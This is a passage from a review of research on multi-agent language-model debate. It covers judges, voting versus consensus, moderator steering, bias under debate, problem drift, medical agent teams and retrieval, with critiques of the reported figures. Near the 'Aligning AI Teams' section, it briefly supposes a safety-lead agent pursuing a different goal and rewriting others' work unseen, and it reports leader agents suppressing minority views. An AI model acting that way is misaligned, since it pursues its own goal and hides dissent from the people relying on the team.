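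The gains may come mostly from training rather than debate. Hu and colleagues tested this by training a single agent with GRPO on the same 1,000 questions. It scored below the trained moderator on every test, but they trained it from a bare prompt instead of one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. It reached only 4.6% on MATH500, while an untrained agent that reasons step by step reached 33.6%. A stronger control would train the step-by-step agent, or take a vote over many of its answers. The trained moderator's system used 8 to 21 times as many tokens as one step-by-step answer, so a vote over that many answers would use about the same number of tokens. The system compares better with other ways of ending a debate, since it used only 23% to 72% as many tokens as debate with a vote.

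The models are small, and the benefit doesn't change steadily with size. With Qwen-2.5-14B debaters, the trained moderator beat the vote by at most 1.2 points on any test and tied on AMC. With the 30-billion-parameter debaters, the lead grew again, mostly on the mathematics tests where formatting is a concern.

A more cautious design keeps the vote unless there are strong grounds to overturn it. A classifier trained by He and colleagues does this, and 81.2% of its reversals were correct, according to *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026). A judge needs this kind of precision on split votes, but Hu and colleagues don't report it for their judge.

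### Whether the best rule depends on the task

Kaesberg and colleagues compared seven decision rules, three consensus thresholds and four kinds of vote, on six tests. Three Llama 3 agents, each with an expert persona generated for the question, discussed the question and used one of the rules to settle on an answer. In a simple vote each agent picks one answer. The other kinds let agents rank the answers, divide points among them or approve as many as they like. Approval voting worked badly because the agents approved almost every answer, and 59% of the MMLU debates ended without a winner.

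With the 8-billion-parameter model, consensus beat voting by an average of 2.8 points on three knowledge tests, and voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on three reasoning tests. Kaesberg and colleagues recommend using consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks.

The larger figure depends heavily on one benchmark. It averages voting's leads of 26.4 points on MuSR (murder mysteries), 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and 0.2 on StrategyQA. Kaesberg's master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, reports that the small model had trouble following the MuSR prompt in the single-agent and consensus runs. The 70-billion-parameter model had no such trouble, and consensus led on MuSR by 1.3 points. With that model, voting's average lead on reasoning drops to 4.4 points, almost all of it from SQuAD, and the consensus lead on knowledge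 drops to 0.7 points.

The SQuAD gap is real at both model sizes but depends on the mix of questions. Some questions have no answer in the passage, and the correct response is to say so. For the small model, voting did better when the passage contained the answer and consensus did better when it didn't. A wrong answer can win a vote if a misleading phrase fools enough agents, whereas consensus gives each agent in turn a chance to object.

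The experiment also varied the length of the debates. Consensus debates ended after 1.42 rounds on average, while agents in the voting debates had to talk for three rounds before they could vote. In a separate test on StrategyQA, longer discussion before the vote slightly lowered accuracy, so debate length may explain some of the difference in results between the rules.

*L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, links the choice between consensus and voting to model size instead. Consensus generally worked better with models of 30 billion parameters or more. Voting worked better with 8-billion-parameter models, which tended to adopt the first or dominant line of argument too readily. That explanation is plausible but doesn't fit Kaesberg and colleagues' knowledge tests, where consensus led voting by more with the smaller model.

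The thesis adds a judge to the same set-up. The judge reads the three agents' final answers, with their reasoning, and writes an answer of its own. With the 70-billion-parameter model, it compared with a simple vote as follows:

| Test | Simple vote | Judge | One agent, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 75.5 | 72.2 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge questions) | 56.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
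| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.7 | 42.9 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA | 81.2 | 82.9 | 78.2 |
| MuSR | 59.3 | 64.2 | 66.8 |
| Hardest level of a mathematics test | 12.0 | 19.2 | 26.7 |

The judge won four comparisons and lost three. Its biggest win was on mathematics, where it still scored well below a single agent, and repeated runs varied enough to account for some of the smaller gaps. The StrategyQA results are again inconclusive, because the smaller model's judge lost to the vote there by 4.8 points. The thesis's results tables are more reliable than its list of takeaways, which accidentally reverses the main finding and recommends voting for knowledge and consensus for logic.

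### Averaging against adjudication in medical reviews

Many practical tasks call for a ranking instead of one answer. Researchers writing a systematic review, a summary of all the studies on a medical question, may have to read thousands of abstracts to find the relevant ones. A model that puts likely studies first lets them stop sooner. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Collaboration for Abstract Screening Towards Automated Systematic Reviews* (Akinseloyin, Jiang and Palade, 2026) compared three ways of combining models on 28 such reviews with 66,622 records.

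Three inexpensive models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) judged whether each record met each of the review's criteria and gave reasons. Another program scored how positive each response was. Akinseloyin and colleagues averaged the three scores and called this majority voting. In the debate, each model read the other two models' answers and could revise its own once. A stronger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, served as adjudicator. It read the three first answers and either gave its own verdict or graded the answers, and the grades weighted the average. The adjudicator never read the debate, so its results are about judging independent answers.

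The main measure is the work saved when reviewers stop after finding 95% of the relevant studies. A value of 0.60 means they read 60 percentage points less of the pile than they would in random order.

| Method | 8 reviews of diagnostic tests | 20 reviews of treatments | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of first answers | 0.680 | 0.606 | $111 |
| Average after debate | 0.579 | 0.589 | $526 |
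| Adjudicator's own verdict | 0.550 | 0.517 | $1,613 |
| Average weighted by adjudicator's grades | 0.593 | 0.525 | $1,613 |

The simple average saved the most work at about one-fifteenth of the adjudicator's cost. On mean average precision, which measures how high the relevant studies rank, it nearly tied with a variant that combines adjudication with averaging. The variant scored slightly higher (0.352 against 0.341 for diagnostic tests, and 0.463 against 0.462 for treatments), although Akinseloyin and colleagues credit the simple average with the best result.

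The scoring may well have put the debate and the adjudicator at a disadvantage to the simple average. The program scored the first answers together with their reasons, but it scored the debated answers only as "positive", "neutral" or "negative", which gives a coarse ranking. The formula for the adjudicator's verdict has the same limitation. But the scoring can't explain why the weighted average saved less work than the simple average, because both used the same detailed scores.

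The debate helped the weakest model, Claude 3 Haiku, whose work saved on the treatment reviews rose from 0.430 to 0.599, almost as high as the average of all three models. But the three models' rankings also became more alike, and averaging them after the debate was no better than averaging their first answers. This fits the theoretical worry that discussion makes errors more similar, although the experiment used three different models instead of copies of one.

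### When a judge reacts to the wrong things

A judge may respond to features of a discussion that have nothing to do with who is right. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Length bias, also called verbosity bias, is a preference for the longer answer. Bandwagon bias is a preference for whatever the majority supposedly believes, which would make the judge reproduce a majority vote with more computation. A judge may also favour the last speaker, whose claims nobody has had a chance to rebut.

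Judges may also prefer models related to themselves. In the screening study, the Gemini adjudicator named the Gemini model's answer the best in 45% of cases on the treatment reviews and the GPT model's in 14%. Working alone, the two models had nearly the same average precision on these reviews (0.389 and 0.395). This suggests favouritism but doesn't prove it, because the Gemini model did slightly better on other measures and the adjudicator gave the two models equal grades on average.

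To detect a bias, researchers change an irrelevant feature and see whether the verdict changes. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with judges that compare two chatbot answers. They swapped the order of the answers, padded one of them, or added a statement that most people preferred one. In a fourth test, they told the judge to reason through the task before looking at the answers. They measured the consistency rate, which is the share of verdicts that stay the same.

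They then added a debate. A critic, prompted to disagree, responded to the judge's verdict, and the judge could revise it. With GPT-4o-mini in both roles, one round lowered consistency on all four tests:

| Change to the prompt | Judge alone | After one round of debate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers | 79% | 67% |
| Lengthen one answer | 72% | 64% |
| Claim that most people prefer one | 75% | 67% |
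| Reason before comparing | 84% | 73% |

Further rounds did not repair the damage, and stronger models showed the same pattern. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias.

Noise could produce much of this pattern. A critic that always disagrees may make verdicts less stable even when the prompt is unaltered, and Ma and colleagues don't describe repeating the unaltered debate to measure this effect. The similar drops in all four rows are consistent with general instability. But instability doesn't explain every result. When a 32-billion-parameter Qwen judge debated a Llama critic, consistency fell by only 2 points for order and 1 point for the claimed majority, but by 8 points for length. This unevenness suggests that the debate did make this judge more susceptible to long answers.

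None of these tests covers the last-speaker problem. To test it, researchers would have to keep the arguments the same and change which side speaks last.

### Whether a panel helps

Adding judges helps more reliably when they don't debate each other. Ma and colleagues also tested a meta-judge that reads several judges' independent verdicts in shuffled order. Its overall consistency was usually within about 2 points of a single judge's. When GPT-4o-mini was the meta-judge and read four verdicts, consistency under order swaps rose from 79% to 85% on one of the two datasets. With two verdicts, consistency was generally lower than a single judge's.

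Debate can also do better if the critic is free of the bias in question. Ma and colleagues used a critic whose internal handling of word positions had been modified to remove order effects. After three rounds with this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency under order swaps was 83%, compared with 79% alone. This approach requires someone to know which bias to remove. Higher consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

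Discussion within a panel can also remove a useful warning of error. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a single round of debate erased the disagreement among judges. Before the debate, the panel was right only 65.3% of the time when the judges were so closely divided that one vote could change the result.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2026) assigns the debate and the voting to different agents. Advocates defend two rival chatbot answers, and a judge scores their arguments on criteria such as accuracy and relevance. Five jurors then read the anonymised transcript and vote separately, and the judge's score breaks any tie. Every role runs on GPT-4-Turbo, but each juror has a persona, such as a retired ethics professor or a technology entrepreneur. In the cheaper of two versions, three advocates per answer argue for one round. In the other, one advocate per answer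 argues for up to five rounds.

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the two versions agreed with human raters 85.1% and 86.3% of the time. A single judge managed 72.5%, with less than a third of the tokens. Harrasse and colleagues broke down the gain of the cheaper version:

| Jury | Agreement with human raters | Same verdict after swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% | 81.7% |
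| One juror with a persona | 74.8% | 83.2% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% | 90.1% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% | 94.8% |

Most of the gain came from having five votes. Personas added another 3.8 points to the five-juror panel, mainly on subjective tasks such as writing and role-play. They added only half a point on coding, mathematics and factual questions.

The advocates' contribution is harder to identify. One juror without a persona has the same score as the single judge that saw no debate. Either the juror read the advocates' arguments and they made no difference to its accuracy, or it did not read them and the breakdown never isolates the effect of the debate. Testing a jury that votes on the two answers without reading any arguments would show whether the advocates contribute.

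The jury's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Harrasse and colleagues report that pairs of jurors agreed 89.5% of the time. If each juror is about as accurate as the single juror with a persona, a majority of five could reach only about 82%, even if it were right every time the jurors split, yet the reported score is 85.1%.

Harrasse and colleagues answer the criticism that their system might work only with a strong proprietary model. They repeated the comparison on 100 questions with Llama-3-70B as the evaluator. This cheaper version still beat a single judge, 73.9% to 68.3%, but its lead over ChatEval, an earlier system in which evaluators debate among themselves, shrank from 6.9 points to 0.8.

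## Experiments on steering the discussion

A moderator can change the outcome of a discussion without giving a verdict. In the Ostrey example, where A and B blame budget cuts and C blames building work, it could do any of these things:

- Let C speak first, so that A and B read about the building work before they repeat the budget argument, or silence the agent with the weakest reasons.
- Forward C's message and drop B's, which only repeats A's.
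- Compare each round's answer with the previous one and step in if the answer has got worse.
- Send individual feedback, for instance by asking A for evidence about this particular building.
- Ask one agent first, and call the others only if its answer looks doubtful.

The same powers can do harm. A moderator that ranks C last would silence the only agent with the right answer.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

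Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, kept the models and prompts fixed and changed only the rules of the discussion. Three models, with about 3, 3 and 21 billion parameters, estimated how a world event would affect US core inflation. They discussed 20 events for two rounds each, and five random seeds per event gave 100 runs of every protocol:

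- **Within-round:** the agents speak in random order, and each reads what the others have already said in the current round.
- **Cross-round:** agents can't see the current round, but in round two they read everything from round one.
- **Rank-adaptive:** this adds a judge model to the cross-round protocol. The judge scores the first-round responses, gives high scorers a better chance of speaking early in round two, and silences the lowest scorer.
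- **No interaction:** the agents never read each other's responses.

Three measures describe the results. The peer-reference rate is the share of turns that name another agent alongside a word such as "agree" or "challenge". Argument diversity measures how few words two responses share. Consensus formation is the fall in the variance of the agents' forecasts,

CF = 1 − (variance in the last round / variance in the first round),

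with negative values set to zero.

| Protocol | Peer references | Argument diversity | Consensus formation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-round | 0.320 | 0.663 | 0.434 |
| Cross-round | 0.282 | 0.640 | 0.359 |
| Rank-adaptive | 0.256 | 0.639 | 0.647 |
| No interaction | – | 0.717 | 0.325 |

Reordering and silencing improved only consensus, and none of the three measures shows whether a forecast was right. The data do not show this either, because they record monthly inflation but not how much of it any one event caused. Some of the events, such as the Zika emergency of 2016, have no plausible link to inflation.

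Even the gain in consensus may not mean that any agent changed its mind. Agents that never interacted scored 0.325, because the measure counts a chance narrowing of the forecasts as agreement and a chance widening as zero. The score for ordinary cross-round debate was statistically indistinguishable from that. Silencing an agent can also narrow the spread by itself. For example, the agents might forecast effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 points, and the judge might silence the third. If the other two repeat their forecasts, consensus formation is about 0.97, provided that the calculation uses only the forecasts made in each round.

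The new speaking order probably contributed little. Agents in this protocol can't read what others say in the current round, so the order of turns in round two doesn't change what anyone sees. The judge's ability to pick the right agent to silence is largely untested. Before the experiment, the judge had to choose a relevant comment over an irrelevant one in five pairs, and the irrelevant comments were about topics such as hiking and film soundtracks.

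Yoa and colleagues found that the order in which a lead agent consulted its helpers had almost no effect on accuracy in competition mathematics. Accuracy averaged 86.9% over three runs with shuffled orders, compared with 87.2% in the usual order. The lead agent consults helpers only when it is unsure, so the order could affect only some of the questions.

### What each agent gets to read

When every agent reads all the others' messages, the total amount of reading grows quickly with the size of the group. The system in *S²-MAD* (2025) therefore forwards only viewpoints that aren't redundant. This substantially reduced token use on five benchmarks while accuracy stayed competitive.

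*HCP-MAD* (2026) limits reading more simply, by letting only two agents debate. A counter goes up each time the pair is deadlocked and resets when the deadlock breaks. The program ends the debate if they agree and passes the question to a further stage if they stay stuck. Adding more debaters left accuracy about the same and raised the cost considerably.

Removing repeated arguments also hides how many agents made them. This discards useful evidence if the agents reached the answer independently, but it may help if they share a mistake. A filter that compares only the text of the messages can't distinguish these cases.

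### When the answer gets worse

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what they call problem drift, in which a discussion gradually moves away from its task and its answers deteriorate. They score the group's answer after every round against a reference answer, from 0 to 1. The change in round r is

FOCUS_r = (score after round r) − (score after round r − 1).

A debate drifts if these changes add up to less than zero over a series of rounds. For example, if a group has the right answer in round two and a wrong one in round three, FOCUS is −1. If it returns to the right answer in round five, the sum is back to zero and the debate has recovered.

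The measure registers any fall in the score, including one caused by a relevant but mistaken argument, so despite its name it doesn't show whether agents have left the subject. Becker and colleagues asked eight people to examine excerpts from 170 drifting debates. The most common problem was a lack of progress (60 cases), followed by poor feedback (45) and a lack of clarity (43). Thirty-five cases fell into a category that covers both going off topic and failing to follow instructions. The annotators found none of the listed errors in 29 cases.

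The main experiments used three copies of Llama 3.1 70B with different expert personas, which discussed each question for seven rounds and voted after each one. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered, of those that drifted | Ended worse than round one | Ended better than round one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 76.3 | 8.5 | 69.9 | 13.2 |
| Summarisation | 74.6 | 19.0 | 54.1 | 37.9 |
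| Following instructions | 20.8 | 44.7 | 11.8 | 6.1 |
| Resolving ambiguous pronouns | 14.9 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 6.8 |
| Multi-step yes-or-no questions | 6.6 | 18.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 |

On all ten tasks in the study, debates made the answer worse more often than they improved it. The high drift rates for translation and summarisation are partly due to the scoring, which measures similarity to a reference text, so a harmless rewording can lower the score slightly and count as drift. Drift is rarer but more serious on multiple-choice questions, because it requires the group to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

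In practice, a moderator has no reference answer to compare with. Becker and colleagues used a judge running on the same model as the debaters to detect drift. It reads the answers from two consecutive rounds and decides whether the later one is worse. On the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, it caught 57% of the drifting rounds, but only 15% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy was 91%, which is lower than the roughly 98% a detector would reach by never raising an alarm, since the reported figures imply that only about 2% of the rounds drifted.

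Researchers tested two responses to drift. One adds an agent that advises the debaters on what has gone wrong, and the other reruns the round. They used the answer key to find the drifting rounds so that the results would not depend on the detector. Out of 373 debates on MMLU-Pro, an average of 49.0 drifted with no intervention, 39.7 with advice and 35.7 with a rerun. Advice prevented 19% of the drifting cases and a rerun prevented 27%. The 31% reduction reported in the paper's abstract comes from a test with weaker debaters.

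The rerun is a useful control because it gives the agents a second chance without guidance. With the stronger model, advice did no better than the rerun. Both figures also depend on the answer key, which ensures that the moderator interrupts only when an answer has just got worse.

The results were less favourable when the judge did the detecting. Seven rounds of debate lowered the Llama agents' accuracy by 4.65 points, and rerunning the flagged rounds reduced the loss to 2.59 points. For Qwen2-7B, advice reduced the loss from 3.66 points to 0.08. The judge and adviser together added 8.5% to the computation for a seven-round debate, a small increase for the accuracy they recovered. But both groups still finished less accurate than they started, and stopping early would have used much less computation. In 99% of cases, the agents first reached agreement within two rounds. Becker and colleagues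 object that early stopping gives up the gains from debates that improve later. This is true, but on these tasks it would prevent more losses than gains. A learned stopping rule like Hu and colleagues' is meant to avoid the losses and keep the gains by judging each debate separately.

### Whether to hold a debate at all

Debating only some questions could save computation and avoid some of this damage. To estimate the possible gain, Fan, Yoon and Ji (2025), in *iMAD*, ran the adversarial design of Liang and colleagues with Gemini 2.0 Flash and compared its answers with those of a single agent. Debate corrected a wrong answer on 11.9% of medical exam questions (MedQA) and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 6.6%. On grade-school word problems (GSM8K), these figures were 19.1% and 14.0%. A perfect selector, which would hold only the debates that correct an error, would score 88.5% on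 MedQA, compared with 76.6% for a single agent and 81.9% for debating every question.

Their own selector works in three steps:

1. One agent answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative and states its confidence in each.
2. A program extracts 41 features from the text, such as readability, sentence structure and hedging words.
3. A small neural network turns these features and the stated confidence into a score, and a debate starts if the score is below 0.7. Fan and colleagues trained this network on two datasets that they didn't use for testing.

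| Method | MedQA accuracy | Tokens per question | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 76.6% | 653 | 71.3% | 618 |
| Vote over five samples | 77.3% | 3,482 | 74.5% | 3,622 |
| Debate every question | 81.9% | 4,034 | 76.4% | 3,446 |
| Debate selected questions | 82.0% | 1,300 | 84.8% | 1,025 |

On MedQA, the selector sent 13.5% of questions to debate and matched the accuracy of debating every question while using a third of the tokens. On GSM8K, it also raised accuracy by 8.4 points, mainly because it skipped most of the debates that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

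The GSM8K gain may not be typical. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored only 71.3% alone in this experiment, but 88.4% on a variant of the same test in Yoa and colleagues' experiments. Fan and colleagues capped outputs at 512 tokens, so some of the errors that debate corrected may have been unfinished answers, which would be easy for a classifier to spot. The vote may also be a weak baseline, because Fan and colleagues' default setting makes a model's output nearly deterministic, and voting among five nearly identical samples improves accuracy little.

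Fan and colleagues argue that a model's confidence is a poor guide to when debate will help, because models are often confident in wrong answers. Yoa and colleagues rely on confidence but measure it differently, using the probability of the least certain token in the final answer. When that probability was at least 0.99, the answer was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% when it was below 0.50. This measure can identify many doubtful answers, but about one in seven of the most confident answers is still wrong and is never reexamined.

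In Yoa and colleagues' system, the lead agent answers alone and stops if it is confident. Otherwise, one helper challenges the answer and the lead agent revises it. If the lead agent is still unsure, a second helper offers support, and the system can then call on an expert. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, this scored 87.2% on competition mathematics, compared with 86.4% for a vote over seven samples and 74.8% for a full debate. The lead over the vote amounts to four questions out of 500, but the system used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote and a tenth as many as the debate. With GPT-4.1-mini, all three methods scored within half a point of each other, and the system again used far fewer tokens. These results are strong evidence that selective debate saves computation, but weaker evidence that it is more accurate than a vote.

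### Moderator feedback in medical teams

An influential early claim for moderators comes from *MDAgents* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system for answering medical questions. A moderator first rates each question's complexity. One doctor agent answers the simple questions. For moderately complex ones, a recruiter assembles a team of specialists. If they disagree after a round, the moderator reviews their discussion and writes feedback for each of them. For the most complex questions, several teams write reports in sequence. A separate agent then gives the final answer.

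The paper's abstract credits moderator review and external medical knowledge with an average accuracy gain of 11.8%. The gain is relative. In percentage points it is 8.5, as the average scores over ten datasets show:

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Without moderator review | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| With moderator review | 77.6% | 80.3% |

Review alone added 5.8 points and retrieval alone 3.4. Together they added slightly less than the 9.2-point sum of those gains, although Kim and colleagues call the combined effect synergistic. The test used 50 questions from each dataset, so the shortfall is three or four questions out of 500 and could easily be due to chance. Moderator review also takes extra calls, and Kim and colleagues didn't compare it with using those calls for another round of discussion or more samples to vote over.

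Later benchmarks are less encouraging, although none repeats this ablation. *MedAgentBoard* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2025) included MDAgents in a wider comparison and found that multi-agent systems did not consistently beat the best single-model prompting on medical text questions. The top score on multiple-choice MedQA, 89.9%, came from a single model that reasoned step by step several times and gave its most common answer. Because the study compared whole systems, its results don't show whether the moderator helped.

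*Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) is the closest retest of the separate parts. It used 862 questions that most models had got wrong. The moderator is a critic that reads the discussion between rounds and points out a specific gap, such as a diagnosis nobody has considered, without supplying the missing content. With GPT-4o-mini, the critic raised the accuracy of a panel of specialists from 18.1% to 20.3%. In a separate set-up with one generalist agent, retrieval before the discussion raised accuracy only from 23.4% to 23.7%. Both gains are smaller than those in the MDAgents ablation, though the questions were harder and the model weaker. The generalist without retrieval did better than the panel with its critic.

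A critic can also help decide which specialists to recruit. In Riccio and colleagues' experiments, agents often failed to recognize when they needed help. GPT-4.1-mini got 75.3% of the hard questions wrong but asked for another specialist on only 3 of 894. On 100 MedQA questions, a fixed panel of GPT-4.1-mini agents scored 44%, and a panel that could decide when to recruit scored 43%. Adding only a critic raised the score to 46%, and recruiting specialists after the critic had identified a gap raised it to 54%. Recruitment helped much less on the full set with GPT-4o-mini, adding 0.8 points to the critic's effect.

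These experiments also suggest how one steering agent could mislead a group. When the critic's diagnosis guided retrieval between rounds, the GPT-4o-mini panel's accuracy was 26.3%. When the same diagnosis also guided recruitment, accuracy fell to 23.0% overall and declined on eight of the nine datasets. GPT-4.1-mini showed a similar drop, from 36.0% to 33.9%. Riccio and colleagues suggest that the new specialist and the retrieved evidence may address the same weakness or produce correlated errors. If the diagnosis is wrong, both will mislead the panel.

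A team leader can also distort a discussion when summarising it. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) checks whether the leaders in MDAgents suppress minority views, give too much weight to authority or overlook contradictions.

Elaborate teams are also slower. MDAgents took an average of 14.7 seconds on a simple question and 226 seconds on a complex one. *ConfAgents* (2025) reports that a medical consultation among several agents can take nearly 50 times as long as a single model's answer, often for a marginal gain in accuracy.

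### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Steering can also matter when agents divide a job instead of debating one answer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the basic team, a project manager splits a programming task among eight coders, who can't message one another.

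One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how to balance them. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught. Teams scored lower than single agents, by 59 points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and by about one point with Sonnet 4.6.

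The second task was to build a news recommender that balances page views against misinformation. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the basic team, in points, across the five models:

| Change | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Manager writes a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
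| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. Having a lead worked well on the sepsis task but made no clear difference on the recommender, where even the group chat did better. Only combining a lead with a specification helped fairly consistently. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap on either task, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety didn't close it either.

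Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent attends to its own part and leaves the whole to others. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. These three behaviours accounted for 76% of the benefit of having a safety lead, but only 6% of the benefit of the specification. The specification seems instead to have made the coders more cautious. The percentages are correlational, because the experiment assigned the team structures but not the behaviours. On the recommender, the same behaviours explained little of the gap.

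A higher safety score doesn't always mean better decisions. A program that treats every patient catches every case of sepsis, but it spends $4,000 on each patient. With Mythos Preview, a safety lead raised the team's score by 79 points, about 19 more than switching to a single agent did. The team therefore favored safety more than the single agent did, and whether that is an improvement depends on how many unnecessary treatments are acceptable for each case caught.

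The evidence for an ethics lead was stronger in the consulting tasks, at least with one model. Teams wrote proposals for ten clients, some of whom wanted help with unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Another Claude model rated proposals from Opus 4.1 teams as less ethical than those from a single Opus 4.1 agent. With an independent ethics lead, the teams scored higher than the single agent, and they scored highest when they were also given a safety document. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the other models.

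One of the eight coders serves as lead, so the team doesn't grow, but the extra testing and repairs use computation. The larger risk is that the lead misunderstands the safety goal or pursues a different one. Such a lead could rewrite any coder's work, and the coders couldn't warn each other directly. The results don't show what would happen in that case, because all the agents in these experiments were cooperative.

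## Experiments that add or remove retrieval

Testing retrieval in a discussion requires comparing the same debate with and without documents, then keeping the documents fixed and comparing results with and without debate. Researchers usually make the first comparison and less often the second.

### One pool, fetched once

The system in *Learning to Break*, called MADKE, searches before the debate and never again:

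1. The program searches for the question and collects five passages from Wikipedia and five short results from Google.
2. Each of two debaters picks up to three useful items, or reports that the pool has nothing helpful, and then answers.
3. In later rounds, each debater picks again with its own previous answer in view, reads the other's response and answers again.
4. After each round, a judge checks whether the answers agree. The debate ends when they do, or after three rounds.
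5. A summariser turns the debaters' answers into one, under instructions to add no opinion of its own.

Picking evidence again in the second round gives a debater another chance to use evidence it ignored. In one example, debaters were asked whether Letters to Cleo or Screaming Trees had more members. One debater picked nothing from the evidence pool and wrongly named Screaming Trees from memory. In the second round it picked items about both bands, read the other debater's answer and switched to Letters to Cleo.

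When the debaters were Qwen1.5-72B models, a pool of documents drawn only from Wikipedia raised average accuracy on five tests by 2.7 points over the same debate without documents. Using only Google raised it by 6.8 points, and using both sources raised it by 8.1. Models with 14 billion parameters or fewer gained little from the pool.

The paper also reports a single model that reads every retrieved item. These are averages of its scores on the five tests, in percent:

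| Model | One agent, step by step, no documents | One agent, all documents | Debate, no documents | MADKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.3 | 52.6 | 51.5 | 59.9 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 45.0 | 46.4 | 51.2 | 61.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.7 | 59.6 | 57.3 | 65.6 |

MADKE leads the single reader by 6 to 15 points, but only the debaters could discard unhelpful items, which seems to matter a great deal. On medical exam questions, textbook passages lowered a single GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 65.5% to 54.5%, while MADKE reached 69.7%. Removing the selection step also hurt the debate's performance, most of all on questions that combine several facts. The paper doesn't test a single agent that picks its own three items, which would show how much of the lead comes from debating.

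One baseline figure may also be wrong. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo with documents overlapped with the reference answers about as much as MADKE's did (0.450 against 0.453), but their graded accuracy was 43.6%, compared with 73.6% for MADKE. The same 43.6% appears for Qwen1.5-32B. If the true figure were nearer 65%, MADKE's average lead with GPT-3.5-Turbo would shrink from 7.3 points to about 3.

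On FEVER, which tests fact-checking against Wikipedia, the single reader beat MADKE with two of the three models. The gaps were 3.4 and 1.8 points on 500 claims, which could be due to chance, so debate showed no measurable benefit on this task.

### Different tools and rewritten queries

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, built a fact-checker with iterative retrieval, in which two debaters keep searching, each with its own tool. One searches an index of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. The paper calls the first the RAG agent, after retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for putting search results into a model's prompt. A debate runs as follows:

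1. Each agent writes a query from the claim and gets the three closest documents from its tool.
2. It explains what the documents show and labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
3. A model scores each answer for faithfulness and answer relevance.
4. If the labels match and all the scores pass their thresholds, the debate ends with that label.
5. Otherwise, each agent reads the other's answer and its own last query, then keeps the query or rewrites it. It searches again and gives a new answer.
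6. If three rounds pass without an accepted answer, a judge decides.

Faithfulness measures groundedness. A language model splits the answer into separate factual statements and checks each against the retrieved documents:

F = (statements that the documents support) / (all statements in the answer).

An answer with four supported statements out of five scores 0.8 and passes the threshold of 0.7. An answer with three out of five scores 0.6, and the debate continues. For answer relevance, the model writes several questions that the answer could be responding to, and a program measures how close they are in meaning to the original question. The average similarity has to reach 0.8.

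Jeong and colleagues set these thresholds from the distribution of scores. Most relevance scores were above 0.8, and many faithfulness scores fell between 0.7 and 0.8, so a stricter limit would have prolonged many debates. The text describes a fresh check in every round, but the printed algorithm adds up each agent's scores over the rounds before comparing them with the thresholds, which would make the check easier to pass each time.

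Neither score measures truth, so two agents that find only misleading documents can pass both checks and end the debate on the wrong label.

The judge sees only debates still unsettled after the third round. It reads the claim, the whole history with the documents, and each agent's average scores. Its prompt describes higher scores as a sign of greater reliability, so it may favour the better-grounded answer even when the documents behind that answer are poor.

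### What the tools and the rewriting add

The clearest experiment in the paper keeps the procedure fixed and changes the agents' tools. It uses GPT-4o-mini and four sets of claims. FEVER and FEVEROUS draw theirs from Wikipedia, FAVIQ turns people's search questions into claims, and AVeriTeC uses claims that circulated in the real world. These are the percentages correct:

| Agents' tools | FEVER | FEVEROUS | FAVIQ | AVeriTeC |
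|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Wikipedia for one agent, none for the other | 65.5 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
| Web for one agent, none for the other | 60.5 | 43.0 | 63.5 | 53.5 |
| Wikipedia for both | 67.5 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 56.5 |
| Web for both | 67.0 | 60.5 | 68.5 | 55.5 |
| Wikipedia for one, web for the other | 73.0 | 71.5 | 77.5 | 62.0 |

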